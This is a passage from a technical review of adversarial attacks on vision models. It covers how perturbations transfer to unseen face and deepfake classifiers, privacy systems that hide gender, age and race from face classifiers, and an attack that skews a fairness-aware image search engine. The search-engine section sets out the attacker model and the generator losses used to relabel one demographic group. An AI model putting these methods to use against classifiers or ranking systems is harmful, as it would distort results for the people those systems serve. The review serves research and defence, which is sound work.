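How well perturbations transfer to another model depends on the loss used to train the generator. Naseer, Khan and colleagues used a loss that trains the generator to widen the difference between the source model's scores for the perturbed and the clean image (*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, NeurIPS 2019). When they trained on paintings with a ResNet-152 as the source, the perturbations changed the label an unseen VGG-16 gave to 87.0% of photographs, compared with 79.2% for the usual loss. They reported that their generators' perturbations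 also transferred better than those from the per-image methods of the time.

Two years later, at the same conference, Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that training on the source model's final decision makes a generator overfit. The early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which take a large perturbation to disrupt. The last layers are specific to the model and its task. The layers in between respond to textures, and these look similar across architectures. Nakka and Salzmann therefore trained the generator to maximise

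‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖²,

where f gives the values in one middle layer, x is the clean image and x̂ the perturbed one. With ε = 10/255, their generators changed 86.8% of labels on unseen models, compared with 76.5% for the 2019 method and 73.5% for an older one.

The training images mattered, but they did not have to match the test images. Training on comics gave 90.8%, slightly more than training on photographs, while chest X-rays gave only 62.0%. The gains from extra training images levelled off at around 5,000. This suggests that someone building a generator to fool an unseen face classifier needs only a moderate number of pictures with similar textures, not the classifier's own training set.

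By 2026 the best per-image methods had overtaken the generators. These are average success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, over 13 test models that include defended ones:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plain iterative gradient sign, per image | 27.7% |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | 69.6% |
| Generator of Nakka and Salzmann | 75.1% |
| Best per-image method | 91.2% |

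The best per-image method, called OPS, averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, which works somewhat like using many source models. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack directly, and their averages for the per-image methods include the source model, a ResNet-50. Even so, the per-image methods differ enough that the choice of baseline matters. The plain iterative method is close to the projected gradient descent used in many studies of demographic classifiers, and a generator that beats it on unseen gender classifiers does not necessarily beat the best per-image methods.

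### Sixty deepfake detectors

The most thorough test of these explanations on faces used detectors that tell real pictures from manipulated ones, rather than age, gender or skin tone classifiers. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. Using two attacks, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector with ε = 8/255 to make it label them "authentic", then tested the perturbed images on the other 59. Each attack therefore had 3,540 ordered pairs of source and unseen model.

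AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attack methods, while CW-EOT optimises the perturbation over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. With full access to the detector, both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images. On unseen detectors, AutoAttack had an average success rate of 7.21% and CW-EOT had one of 19.52%.

Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that were alike except in one respect. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which success was higher when source and unseen model had that feature in common:

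| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The CW-EOT results support the idea of shared patterns in the data. Similar data can't fully explain the AutoAttack results, though, because the backbone made a large difference even with the data and pretraining held fixed. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise found much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than from a ResNet to vision transformers.

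The detectors were still vulnerable despite the low averages. Mamede and colleagues also checked, for each image, whether any perturbation from a pool of sources succeeded. After they excluded sources with the same backbone and those whose training data contained all of the unseen model's manipulated images, the success rate was still 64.48%. However, the pool gives an attacker 60 or 80 tries per image, depending on the detector. If each of 60 tries had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed for 95% of images. The 64.48% is therefore an upper limit for someone who can keep testing against the unseen model, and someone with a single upload should expect a much lower success rate. The pool also included sources that shared pretraining with the unseen model, which had the largest effect under CW-EOT.

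The ranking of shared features may carry over to demographic classifiers better than the percentages do. Deepfake detectors look for traces of manipulation that can be very faint, whereas age and gender also show in the shape of a face, which a small perturbation barely changes. The detectors were also weak. On a mixture of manipulations, they ranked a random fake above a random real image only 75% of the time on average, and weak models may be easier to fool. The attacks only tried to make fakes pass as authentic, and each kind of detector was trained only once. The most relevant result is probably the one on pretraining, since DeepFace's demographic models also began as a face recognition network. Measuring the effect on unseen gender classifiers, image rankers and commercial models requires direct tests.

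### Two labels or many

A gender classifier with two labels has only one possible wrong answer for each face, so any error gives the label the attacker wanted. FairFace has seven race groups, so each face has six possible wrong labels. If a perturbation makes an unseen race classifier wrong on 30% of faces, and the errors spread evenly over those six labels, only 5% of faces receive the label the attacker chose.

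To change a two-way classifier's answer, a perturbation only has to reverse the difference between two scores. With seven labels, a perturbation aimed at a particular wrong label has to make that label score higher than the other six. For the same error to appear on an unseen model, the perturbation must push both models toward that label, not just away from the correct one.

The gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one is widest when there are very many labels. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the basic attack with four source models made one vision transformer wrong on 32.2% of images but produced the chosen label on 0.0%. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted errors did not transfer between architectures. That is no longer true in general, since the best targeted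 method in the Wang benchmark produced the chosen label on 41.5% of images with the same transformer, using one source model and 300 steps per image.

Age falls between the two-label and many-label cases. A check at 18 has two outcomes, but only an error in one direction helps someone pass, and a shift into the next age band may be enough. Making a seven-year-old look 25 to an unseen model is closer to the many-label case. Errors don't always transfer even when there are only two labels, as with the deepfake detectors.

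### How to measure transfer

An unseen model makes some mistakes on clean images and more when noise of any kind is added, but neither kind of mistake is transfer. Suppose an unseen gender classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 clean images. It misclassifies 285 of those (30%) when the perturbation is added, and 57 (6%) when random noise of equal size is added instead. The perturbation itself is responsible for the difference of 24 percentage points, with a margin of roughly 3 points either way for a sample this small. Counting all wrong answers after the attack would include mistakes the model already made on clean images, and would give a rate of up to 33.5% (335 of 1,000).

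Researchers often skip one of these steps when calculating the figures they publish. Wang and colleagues, for example, count every wrong answer as a success. Against one adversarially trained model, all the gradient-based methods in their benchmark had success rates between 39.7% and 49.7%, even those that hardly transferred to other models. On the same model, nearly all targeted attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that this model misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without any attack.

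Naseer and colleagues compared their attack with random noise. In their hardest test, they trained a generator on paintings against a network that classifies chest X-rays, and applied it to photographs. With ε = 10/255, the generator changed 47.1% of a VGG-19's labels and random noise changed 23.6%, so half of the apparent success did not come from the generator's training. With ε = 32/255, noise alone changed 61.1% of the labels.

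Tramèr and colleagues further restrict the count to images on which the perturbation fooled the source model. This separates transfer from failures to find a perturbation. It is useful for comparing explanations, but it overstates what an attacker would achieve on a full set of photographs. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the perturbed pictures as ordinary image files before testing, because rounding to whole pixel values can remove part of a perturbation.

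When a classifier has two labels, errors should be counted separately for each. If a perturbation makes an unseen classifier label everyone "male", half the labels in a balanced test set will be wrong, all of them for women. For age checks, the flip rate that Sarridis and colleagues use already counts changes in only one direction, but faces that cross the threshold with noise alone still have to be subtracted.

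## Privacy methods tested on classifiers they were not trained on

Between 2017 and 2020, Vahid Mirjalili, Sebastian Raschka, Arun Ross and co-workers built four systems that alter a portrait so that gender classifiers fail on it but face matchers still work. They tested each system on classifiers not used to train it, so the results are direct evidence of transfer.

The systems are meant for face databases. An organisation that stores portraits to check people's identities may not need to know their gender or age, but anyone with access to the files can run a demographic classifier on them. Mirjalili and Ross first computed a separate perturbation for each image against one gender classifier, but they later reported that these perturbations did not transfer to other classifiers.

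The later systems are generators that redraw the whole face, with no fixed limit ε on how much each pixel can change. Only the training loss keeps the result close to the original, so their error rates aren't comparable with those of an attack limited to ε = 8/255.

### The semi-adversarial network

*Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2017) connects three networks for training. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, produces the altered portrait. A gender classifier, 96% accurate on CelebA, scores the result, and the face matcher, VGG-Face, turns each face into a list of 2,622 numbers. Only the autoencoder is used after training. The method is called "semi-adversarial" because the altered portrait should fool the gender classifier but not the matcher.

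The autoencoder also receives a gender prototype, which is the average of all 65,160 male or all 92,190 female training images. It processes a portrait in four steps:

1. The software stacks the portrait, in grey and 224 by 224 pixels, with the prototype of the person's own gender.
2. An encoder compresses the stack to a grid of 56 by 56 points with 12 values each.
3. A decoder expands the grid back to full size, with 128 values per pixel.
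4. The software adds a prototype again, and a final layer combines everything into one grey image.

The prototype used in step 4 determines the output image. A prototype of the person's own gender produces an image X′ₛ that a gender classifier should still classify correctly, while one of the opposite gender produces an image X′ₒ that it should misclassify. A weighted average of the two prototypes produces a neutral version. This method resembles the perturbation that Tramèr and colleagues made from the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, except that a trained network determines how the average face is used.

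The combined loss has three terms:

J = λ_D · J_D + λ_G · J_G + λ_M · J_M.

The pixel term J_D measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the original X, pixel by pixel. The gender term is

J_G = S(y, f(X′ₛ)) + S(1 − y, f(X′ₒ)),

where y is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, f is the classifier's probability of "male", and S is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from its target. For a man's portrait, suppose the classifier gives X′ₒ a probability of 0.8 of being male. The second part of the term is then −ln 0.2, or 1.61. It falls to 0.11 once the probability has dropped to 0.1. The matcher term is

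J_M = ‖R(X′ₛ) − R(X)‖²,

where R stands for the 2,622 numbers from VGG-Face.

In the 2017 experiments, Mirjalili and colleagues first trained the autoencoder with the pixel term alone, until it could rebuild a face. They then dropped that term and trained with the gender and matcher terms, J_G + J_M, weighted equally, so nothing directly penalised changes to the pixels. The matcher term covers only X′ₛ, not X′ₒ, the image that hides the person's gender.

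The perturbations overfitted to the training classifier when the network was not also trained on X′ₛ, the image that leaves gender unchanged. Nobody needs a network that leaves gender alone, but having to produce both images probably makes the network rely more on the difference between the two prototypes, which other classifiers also respond to, and less on quirks of the one classifier.

### Results on two unseen classifiers

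Mirjalili and colleagues tested the opposite-gender images on IntraFace, a research program, and on a commercial gender classifier that they did not name. These are the error rates on four sets of photographs:

| Photographs | IntraFace, before | IntraFace, after | Commercial, before | Commercial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.7% | 39.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| MUCT | 8.0% | 39.2% | 5.1% | 25.4% |
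| LFW | 33.4% | 72.5% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| AR | 16.9% | 53.8% | 9.3% | 26.9% |

The methods also cause errors in classifiers they were not trained on, but they protect only a minority of people against the better classifier. This commercial software still classified 73% to 86% of the altered portraits correctly.

With only two labels, an error rate of 50% gives the most protection, because the classifier's answers then carry no information about the true label. The highest error rate in the table, 72.5%, gives less, because someone who knows the classifier is wrong that often can reverse every answer and be right on 72.5% of the images.

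To measure how much their method impaired face recognition, Mirjalili and colleagues ran a commercial face matcher, set so that it wrongly matched 1% of pairs showing different people. With the opposite-gender prototype, the share of true matches it found fell from 99.88% to 98.44% on MUCT, from 94.97% to 90.81% on AR and from 90.29% to 83.45% on LFW. The share of missed matches, which are the errors users notice in a system that checks people at a door, rose thirteenfold on MUCT, from 0.12% to 1.56%.

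The drop was much smaller for the same-gender images, at 0.27 percentage points on LFW. That could be because the matcher term covered them, or because the person's apparent gender did not have to change.

### Five networks instead of one

People could often still tell the gender of a face that the 2017 network had altered, which implies that some classifier could too. To reach more classifiers, Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018), in *Gender Privacy*, trained five semi-adversarial networks, each against a different gender classifier. This only helps if the five classifiers differ in their mistakes. They compared three ways of making them differ:

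- Start each classifier from different random weights.
- Also copy the photographs of a random tenth of the training set four times, choosing different people for each classifier.
- Instead copy a random tenth of the photographs of Black people 40 times, again with a different tenth for each classifier.

They chose the last option, which reduced the classifiers' average error on MORPH, a set in which about 77% of the images show Black people, from 6.3% to 5.6%. It had less effect on diversity, which was the goal. On a measure of how much the five classifiers disagree, it scored 0.083 on MORPH, compared with 0.079 for random weights alone, and 0.045 on CelebA, compared with 0.047.

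The 2017 prototypes averaged faces of all ages and races, so blending one into a photograph could also shift the person's apparent age or race. The ensemble instead used eight prototypes, one for each combination of gender, two age groups and two race groups. For a young white woman, for example, the opposite-gender prototype was the average face of young white men.

Mirjalili and colleagues tested the five networks on nine unseen gender classifiers, although one was a version of another that averaged its answers over seven changes of lighting and contrast. The effects of individual networks varied widely, and some outputs made gender easier to classify than in the original photograph. For each classifier, however, at least one of the five outputs could fool it on a given image.

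This result is much weaker than it sounds, because picking the best of the five outputs requires access to the classifier the person is hiding from. For a man's portrait, the best output was the one to which that classifier gave the lowest probability of "male". If each output fools a classifier 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the five will succeed on 83% of portraits. But someone who can upload only one picture, and doesn't know which is best, will succeed on 30%.

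*FlowSAN* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2019) tested the ensemble on six unseen classifiers and reported equal error rates. The equal error rate is a classifier's error rate at the cutoff where it mislabels men and women at the same rate, so a perturbation that only pushes every face towards "male" doesn't raise it. The average was 10% on the original photographs, 57% with the best of the five outputs and 31% with one chosen at random.

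Mirjalili and colleagues point out that choosing at random has an advantage, because someone who sees the answer "female" cannot tell whether that output flipped the label, and so doesn't know whether to reverse it. Averaging the five images into one gave a higher error, 40%, but averaging only three made the commercial classifier more accurate, with an equal error rate of 5%, compared with 13% on the untouched photographs.

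### Networks in sequence

FlowSAN applies semi-adversarial networks one after another. Mirjalili and colleagues trained the first network, ran the entire training set through it, and trained the next on the altered images against a different gender classifier. They trained each later network the same way on its predecessor's output. The loss now kept all three terms throughout, and the matcher term applied to the opposite-gender image. Both the matcher term and the pixel term compared each result with the original photograph, so that the loss would penalize small changes that added up along the chain.

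The six unseen classifiers were the commercial one, IntraFace, AFFACT (an attribute classifier by some of the researchers behind the fast flipping attribute algorithm) and three networks that the team trained itself. Averaged over four datasets, the equal error rates were:

| Unseen classifier | Original | Random pick from five | FlowSAN, three networks | FlowSAN, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
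| Commercial | 13% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| IntraFace | 10% | 41% | 65% | 80% |
| AFFACT | 9% | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Trained on MORPH | 10% | 38% | 53% | 75% |
| Trained on LFW | 12% | 25% | 48% | 59% |
| Trained on both | 5% | 32% | 51% | 57% |
| Average | 10% | 31% | 49% | 64% |

With three networks, the average is almost exactly what random guessing would give. This is a large improvement on 2017, especially for the commercial classifier. The team's own three classifiers were trained on MORPH and LFW, while the semi-adversarial networks were trained on CelebA, so the errors did not depend on shared training photographs. A likely reason is that blending in an average male or female face changes both faint textures and the visible features that any gender classifier uses.

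But the average of 49% overstates the protection, because error rates above 50% on some classifiers offset rates below 50% on others. Someone with a few altered portraits of people whose gender they know could find out which classifiers are usually wrong and reverse their answers. IntraFace would then err on 35% of faces instead of 65%. With this correction, the average across all six classifiers falls to 43% with three networks and 34% with five, so past a certain point, adding networks makes gender easier to recover.

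Mirjalili and colleagues recommend stopping at three for this reason. However, they chose that number based on results from the six test classifiers. The right number for another classifier could be different, and a person hiding from an unknown classifier has no way to check it.

*InfoScrub* (2021) tackles the reversal problem by making the classifier uncertain instead of wrong. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no attribute is 0 bits when the classifier is certain and 1 bit when it gives both answers equal probability. Across ten attributes, average entropy rose from 0.2 bits, about that of a 97% to 3% split between the answers, to 0.81 bits, that of a 75% to 25% split. The paper also found that image-editing networks trained to fool one fixed classifier fail to generalise to unseen ones, which agrees with the experience of Mirjalili and Ross.

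### Choosing among gender, age and race

The 2017 network, the ensemble and FlowSAN handled only gender. Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020), in *PrivacyNet*, built a single generator that lets a person choose which attributes to hide among gender, race and age. It takes a colour photograph and a list of target labels, such as "female, same race, over 45". The labels cover two genders, two race groups (Caucasian and African descent) and three age groups (up to 30, 31 to 45, and over 45). Since each attribute can also stay as it is, one photograph has 15 possible altered versions.

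The generator G trains alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered photographs from real ones and also to predict the attributes. The generator's loss is

L = L_real + 4 · L_attr + 4 · L_match + 4 · L_cycle.

L_real is lower when the discriminator takes the altered image for a real photograph. L_attr is lower when it predicts the target labels, and L_match is the squared difference between the VGG-Face outputs, as before. The last term is new:

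L_cycle = ‖X − G(G(X, new labels), old labels)‖₁.

The reconstruction term sends the altered face back through the generator with the original labels and adds up the differences between the result and the original photograph. The generator could not restore a scar or the shape of the nose if it had destroyed that detail in the first pass, so this term discourages changes that the chosen attribute doesn't need.

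Mirjalili and colleagues tested PrivacyNet on three unseen gender classifiers but only one race classifier and one age estimator, both commercial. On the commercial gender classifier, the equal error rate rose to between 20% and 40%, depending on the dataset and the version. On the other two, AFFACT and IntraFace, it rose above 60%, so reversing their answers would bring the error below 40%.

Race was the hardest attribute to hide. The equal error rate rose from about 1% to about 20% on CelebA and UTKFace, but only to about 10% on MORPH and MUCT. Even at a 20% error rate, four out of five people are still labelled correctly, in a test with two labels. For CelebA and MUCT, the team took its race labels from the same commercial software and corrected them by hand, which may have made the software seem more accurate on the original photographs than it was.

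Results for age depended on the target age group. With "over 45" as the target, the average error of the age estimator rose from about 5 years to about 15, and to about 20 on RaFD, a set of posed portraits in which most people look young. Targeting the youngest group also worked on most datasets, but targeting the middle group hardly changed the estimates. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that faces do not age at an even pace, so the change in texture is smaller for the middle group. Another reason may be that just under half of the images in CelebA, MORPH and MUCT already showed someone in that group, so the generator had little to change in them.

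Classifiers could still read the attributes that the user had not selected. The race classifier's error remained near 1% when the generator changed only gender or age, and the age estimator's error stayed at about 5 years when age was not a target. An older method, by Sim and Zhang, hid race slightly better but also affected race classification when set to change only gender.

### What it costs to keep a face matchable

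Hiding gender is easy if nobody needs to recognise the face afterwards. A 2014 method by Othman and Ross, which blends each portrait with one of a person of the opposite gender, raised the average equal error rate on the six FlowSAN classifiers to 46%. But it ruined the portraits for recognition. Mirjalili and colleagues ran four unseen matchers on the same images, set so that they wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs showing different people:

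| Method | Gender, equal error rate | True matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 10% | 76.3% |
| Blending with another face | 46% | 9.1% |
| Ensemble, random pick from five | 31% | 65.6% |
| Ensemble, average of five | 40% | 48.1% |
| FlowSAN, three networks | 49% | 61.9% |
| FlowSAN, five networks | 64% | 35.4% |

FlowSAN with three networks is the best compromise in the table. Mirjalili and colleagues call its matching performance "comparable" to that on unmodified images, which is generous because the matchers lost 14.4 percentage points, or nearly one true match in five. That loss could be acceptable for sorting a photo album but would be hard to justify for a system that controls access.

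PrivacyNet provides the clearest evidence that fooling gender classifiers conflicts with preserving face matching. Mirjalili and colleagues also trained a generator without the matcher term. Gender classifiers made more errors on its images, and the faces looked more realistic, but matching performance declined severely on three unseen matchers. With the term, matching stayed very close to that on the original photographs. PrivacyNet preserved matching better than FlowSAN did, but it fooled the commercial gender classifier no more often than FlowSAN.

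Part of the conflict follows from the loss. If training drove the matcher term to zero, VGG-Face would produce the same 2,622 numbers for the altered face as for the original, and any gender classifier that works from those numbers would give the same result for both. The systems succeed because the term never quite reaches zero and because other classifiers use other information in the picture.

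DeepFace's gender, age and race models may be unusually hard for these systems to fool, because all three began as VGG-Face, the network whose output the systems are designed to preserve. Retraining has changed the models' weights, so this argument doesn't apply to them exactly, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Face matchers encode gender. *Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (2020) describes identity and attributes as highly entangled in the numbers these networks produce, so that suppressing one affects the other. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) used this to attack protected templates, the lists of numbers that a matcher can store in place of pictures. Matchers give higher similarity scores to two people of the same gender, and a template has to preserve some of that pattern to keep matching. The attack needed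 only a small set of face images and the ability to run the protection software, and it inferred gender with high success from templates protected by two leading methods. The paper did not test altered photographs, but the same pattern should survive in any photograph that still matches well.

Software can hide a person's identity without changing their apparent gender, because a face matcher could mistake them for many other people of the same gender. Hiding gender while keeping identity is harder, because gender is part of what makes the person match. Later designs make the same compromise between hiding gender and keeping identity. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025) describes Gender-AN, a network for hiding gender whose loss again combines attribute, face matcher, adversarial and reconstruction terms.

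### Invisible-Face and photographs on social media

Someone who posts a portrait online usually cares more about how it looks than about whether a face matcher accepts it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a system for such users in *Invisible-Face*. They assume that a platform alters photographs before publishing them, to stop outsiders from collecting users' ages, genders and races in bulk. Their method returns to small perturbations, with a budget of 8/255, and confines them to part of the face.

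The software first looks for the smallest rectangle that contains the information classifiers need. It tries rectangles around the eyes, nose and mouth and scores each by its area and by how much the classifiers' outputs change when they are given only that part of the picture. A generator then produces a perturbation for the chosen rectangle. The software adds to it a faint step in the direction of the source model's gradient, which is averaged over several attributes and corrected for how it varies among slightly altered copies of the image. During training, another network tries to remove the perturbation from the images, so the generator learns perturbations that survive some processing.

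Yang and colleagues count a success only if the classifiers get every targeted attribute wrong on the same image. A method that fooled gender, age and race classifiers 80% of the time each, independently, would succeed on only 51% of images. On UTKFace, an age prediction counts as wrong if it is in the wrong 20-year band.

Their research classifiers were six standard networks: three ResNets of different depths, MobileNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They computed perturbations against one network and tested them on the other five, where success was on average 17.2% lower. The drop was 50% to 62.5% for three tools built to hide identity, which the team had adapted to target attributes, and more than 60% for the other methods. However, the six networks appear to have been trained on the same face collections, and Mamede and colleagues found that shared training data can make perturbations transfer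 much more easily between deepfake detectors.

The more informative test measured how often the methods fooled four commercial services (Baidu Brain, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun and Face++) about gender, age and facial expression, using about 6,000 photographs. Invisible-Face had the highest success rate of the perturbation-based privacy methods, but Yang and colleagues call that rate only moderate. An image generator that edits the whole face fooled the services more often but preserved the picture much less well.

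They also combine success M and naturalness N, each between 0 and 1, in a single score:

H = 2 / (1/M + 1/N).

Invisible-Face scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on the four services. Since N cannot exceed 1, the lowest score implies that all three attributes came out wrong on at least 42% of images. That is a substantial share for services whose models the team could not inspect, but it includes errors the services would have made on unaltered photographs.

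Chhabra and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their own gender classifier to almost nothing, but left open whether their perturbations would work on other classifiers. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the method and found in the same test that it did much worse on the commercial services. The single-step gradient sign method and projected gradient descent also did much worse there, so success with full access to a classifier was a poor predictor of success on a service.

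Invisible-Face takes about 1.45 seconds per photograph on a single graphics card, mostly to find the rectangle. Its success rate stays above 86% on the research networks when it targets ten CelebA labels at once. Purification with denoising networks trained on pairs of protected and original photographs reduced success by only about 10%, but purification with inpainting, one of the recovery methods studied in *PrivacyProber* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022), reduced it to 69.7%.

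Unlike the semi-adversarial networks, Invisible-Face has no face matcher in its loss. Yang and colleagues measured how natural the pictures looked but did not test whether software could still recognise the person. It is therefore still unknown whether a perturbation that hides age, gender and race from commercial services also leaves a face matchable. They also found that eight recent tools for hiding identity fooled attribute classifiers less than 3% of the time, which fits the lopsided conflict described above.

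### Re-tests on newer classifiers

PrivacyNet seems to be the only one of the four systems by Mirjalili and colleagues that anyone tested again in 2025 or 2026. Yang and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description for their comparison, because its code was not available. Its success on the six research networks, none of which it had trained against, was slightly lower than that of methods with full access. Yang and colleagues write that it also "performs well" on the four commercial services, but it did no better there than Invisible-Face, whose success they call moderate.

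The result on the research networks is surprisingly good, perhaps too good. All three attributes had to be wrong at once, so the success rate cannot be higher than the error rate for race alone. In 2020 the error rate for race was at most 20%, while most methods in the 2025 comparison had high success rates, many around 90%. Either the rebuilt version alters faces much more strongly than the original did, or the research networks are far easier to fool about race than the commercial classifier of 2020. The task also differed, with five race labels in 2025 and two in 2020. None of the six architectures is newer than 2017, so this part of the comparison provides little evidence about current classifiers.

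In *GAN-Invert*, Kashyap and Ali (2026) trained a network to reconstruct original faces from protected ones. They report success against ten well-known privacy methods but name none of the systems by Mirjalili and colleagues among them. There appears to be no published test of the 2017 network, the ensemble or FlowSAN on any classifier from 2025 or 2026, and no test of PrivacyNet or Invisible-Face on FairFace, DeepFace, MiVOLO or a vision-language model. Mirjalili and colleagues did not name the commercial programs in the original experiments, so nobody else can run the successors of those programs on the same images.

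## An experiment on a fairness-aware image search engine

The privacy experiments measured how often a classifier gave the wrong answer. Many working systems use that answer for another task, such as ordering search results. In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) tested whether perturbed photographs could distort that order. They built an image search engine that balances its results across skin tone and gender, trained generators to fool DeepFace and FairFace, and added the perturbed photographs to the engine's collection. Their experiment is also the main evidence on skin tone, which the privacy systems did not try to hide.

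### The attacker and the search engine

The attacker in this experiment supplies pictures to the search engine, for example by owning an image-hosting site that it crawls. They don't know which model matches pictures to queries, what else is in the engine's collection, or how the engine makes its results fair. They can't alter the engine's training data, only add pictures later. To influence the results of a single query, they need to control a share of the pictures that match it, which may be a tiny part of the whole collection.

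The engine answers a query in three steps:

1. It converts the query and every picture into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and collects the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's.
2. A slower model examines the query together with each of these pictures and gives the picture a relevance score.
3. A fair re-ranker reorders the scored pictures, so that the top results don't come almost entirely from one group.

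The attack targets the third step. Re-rankers often aim for demographic parity, which *hyperFA*IR* (2025) describes as visibility in proportion to each group's share of the population. DetConstSort, which LinkedIn developed for its job candidate search, does this by setting minimum counts, so it needs a group label for every candidate. If a third of the candidates belong to a group, the top three must include at least one of them and the top six at least two.

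Ghosh and colleagues mainly attacked a re-ranker from the e-commerce company Shopify that needs no such labels. Karako and Manggala (2018), in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, run a modest number of labelled photographs through an ordinary image network and average the embeddings for each group. The re-ranker then fills the list from the top. At each place it picks the picture i with the highest value of

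λ · rel(i) + (1 − λ) · min over j of Σᵥ |d(i, v) − d(j, v)|.

Here rel(i) is the relevance score, j runs over the pictures already in the list, v runs over the group averages, and d is the distance between two embeddings. The second part is large when a picture's distances to the group averages differ from those of every picture already chosen.

Suppose the first place has gone to a light-skinned person whose picture is at a distance of 10 from the light-skinned average and 14 from the dark-skinned one. Two candidates remain. One is light-skinned, with a relevance of 0.9 and distances of 10.5 and 13.5. The other is dark-skinned, with a relevance of 0.7 and distances of 14 and 10. With λ = 0.14, their values are

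0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 1 = 0.99 and 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.86 × 8 = 6.98,

so the dark-skinned candidate takes second place despite the lower relevance.

The setting λ = 0.14 comes from a case study by Karako and Manggala with a single query picture. Ranking by relevance alone returned ten men. With the re-ranker, half of the people in the top ten were women, and nine of the ten pictures were still relevant. Ghosh and colleagues kept this value, although they measured relevance with a different model. If that model's scores are on a different scale, the same λ balances relevance and fairness differently.

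### Training a generator to move one group

The attack builds on a method by Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. A generator G takes a picture x and outputs a pattern of the same size. The software shrinks the pattern if it exceeds the budget,

δ = G(x) · min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖),

where ‖G(x)‖ is the largest change to any one pixel value. It adds δ to the picture, clips the result to the valid range and passes it to the source model. The loss then depends on the source model's answer, and training adjusts only the generator. With a budget of 10/255, generators of this kind changed the label of 80.8% of ImageNet photographs on one source model, VGG-16, and 98.3% on another, Inception-v3. A trained generator needed about 0.3 milliseconds per picture, fast enough to process an entire image-hosting site.

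A generator that causes as many classification errors as possible, even one for every face, may still have no effect on a ranking. For example, if 8 of 12 candidates are light-skinned and 4 are dark-skinned, swapping every label leaves 8 labelled "dark" and 4 labelled "light". A ranker that counts labels then puts 4 "dark" and 2 "light" people in the top six. These are really 4 light-skinned and 2 dark-skinned people, as before. Shopify's re-ranker has the same symmetry, because the sum in its formula doesn't change if every picture's distances to the two group averages are swapped.

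Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained the generator to relabel one group and leave the others alone. The attacker picks a source group s and a target group t, and the generator minimises two losses:

L_move = average of ℓ(x′, t) over pictures of people in group s,

L_keep = average of ℓ(x′, y) over pictures of everyone else.

In both losses, x′ is the perturbed picture, y is the person's own label, and ℓ is the source model's loss for a given label. If the aim is to have dark-skinned men classified as light-skinned men, the first loss falls as the source model becomes more confident in that label for their portraits. The second rises if the perturbation also changes the label of someone else, such as a light-skinned woman.

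They trained generators with four aims: to make classifiers label dark-skinned men as light-skinned men, to do the reverse, to make them label everyone as light-skinned men, and to make them label light-skinned men as any other group. The last two aims use a looser version of the method that allows several source or target groups. They trained one generator for each aim on each of two source models, DeepFace and FairFace, for a total of eight.

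### Photographs and measures

The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Crowd workers had already judged the skin type and gender of the people in them, and the creators of those labels had grouped the Fitzpatrick skin types into "light" and "dark". Of the 8,692 pictures of one person, 5,216 were of light-skinned men, 2,536 of light-skinned women, 714 of dark-skinned men and 226 of dark-skinned women.

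The three queries were "Tennis Player", "Person eating pizza" and "Person at table", which returned 131, 75 and 124 pictures. Ghosh and colleagues kept these 330 pictures out of the generators' training data. They then perturbed 20%, 50%, 70% or all of the pictures for each query, with a budget of 10/255, and looked at lists of 10 to 50 results. They also gave the re-ranker embeddings from Faster R-CNN, InceptionV3 and ResNet-18, none of which was trained to predict demographic groups. These combinations give well over a thousand settings, but they all reorder the same 330 pictures.

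Two measures describe how a group fares in a list. *Skew* is the group's share of the top k results divided by its share of all candidates, so 1 means proportional representation. *Attention* also takes account of position, because people look mostly at the first few results. The result at place k gets

100 × 0.36 × 0.64ᵏ⁻¹

units of attention, which is 36 for the first place, 23 for the second and 15 for the third. The 0.36 comes from a 2011 report that the top Google result received 36.4% of clicks. A group's attention is the average over its members.

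To summarise the effect of an attack on either measure, Ghosh and colleagues define its effectiveness:

η = (% change for light-skinned men) − (lowest % change among the other three groups).

The changes are relative to the list that the same re-ranker produces from unperturbed pictures. If attention to light-skinned men rises by 10% and attention to dark-skinned women, the group that fares worst, falls by 20%, then η is 30%.

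### Results

Perturbing only 20% of the pictures (15 photographs for the pizza query) produced an η for attention of about 30%. Perturbing all of them raised it above 50% at some list lengths.

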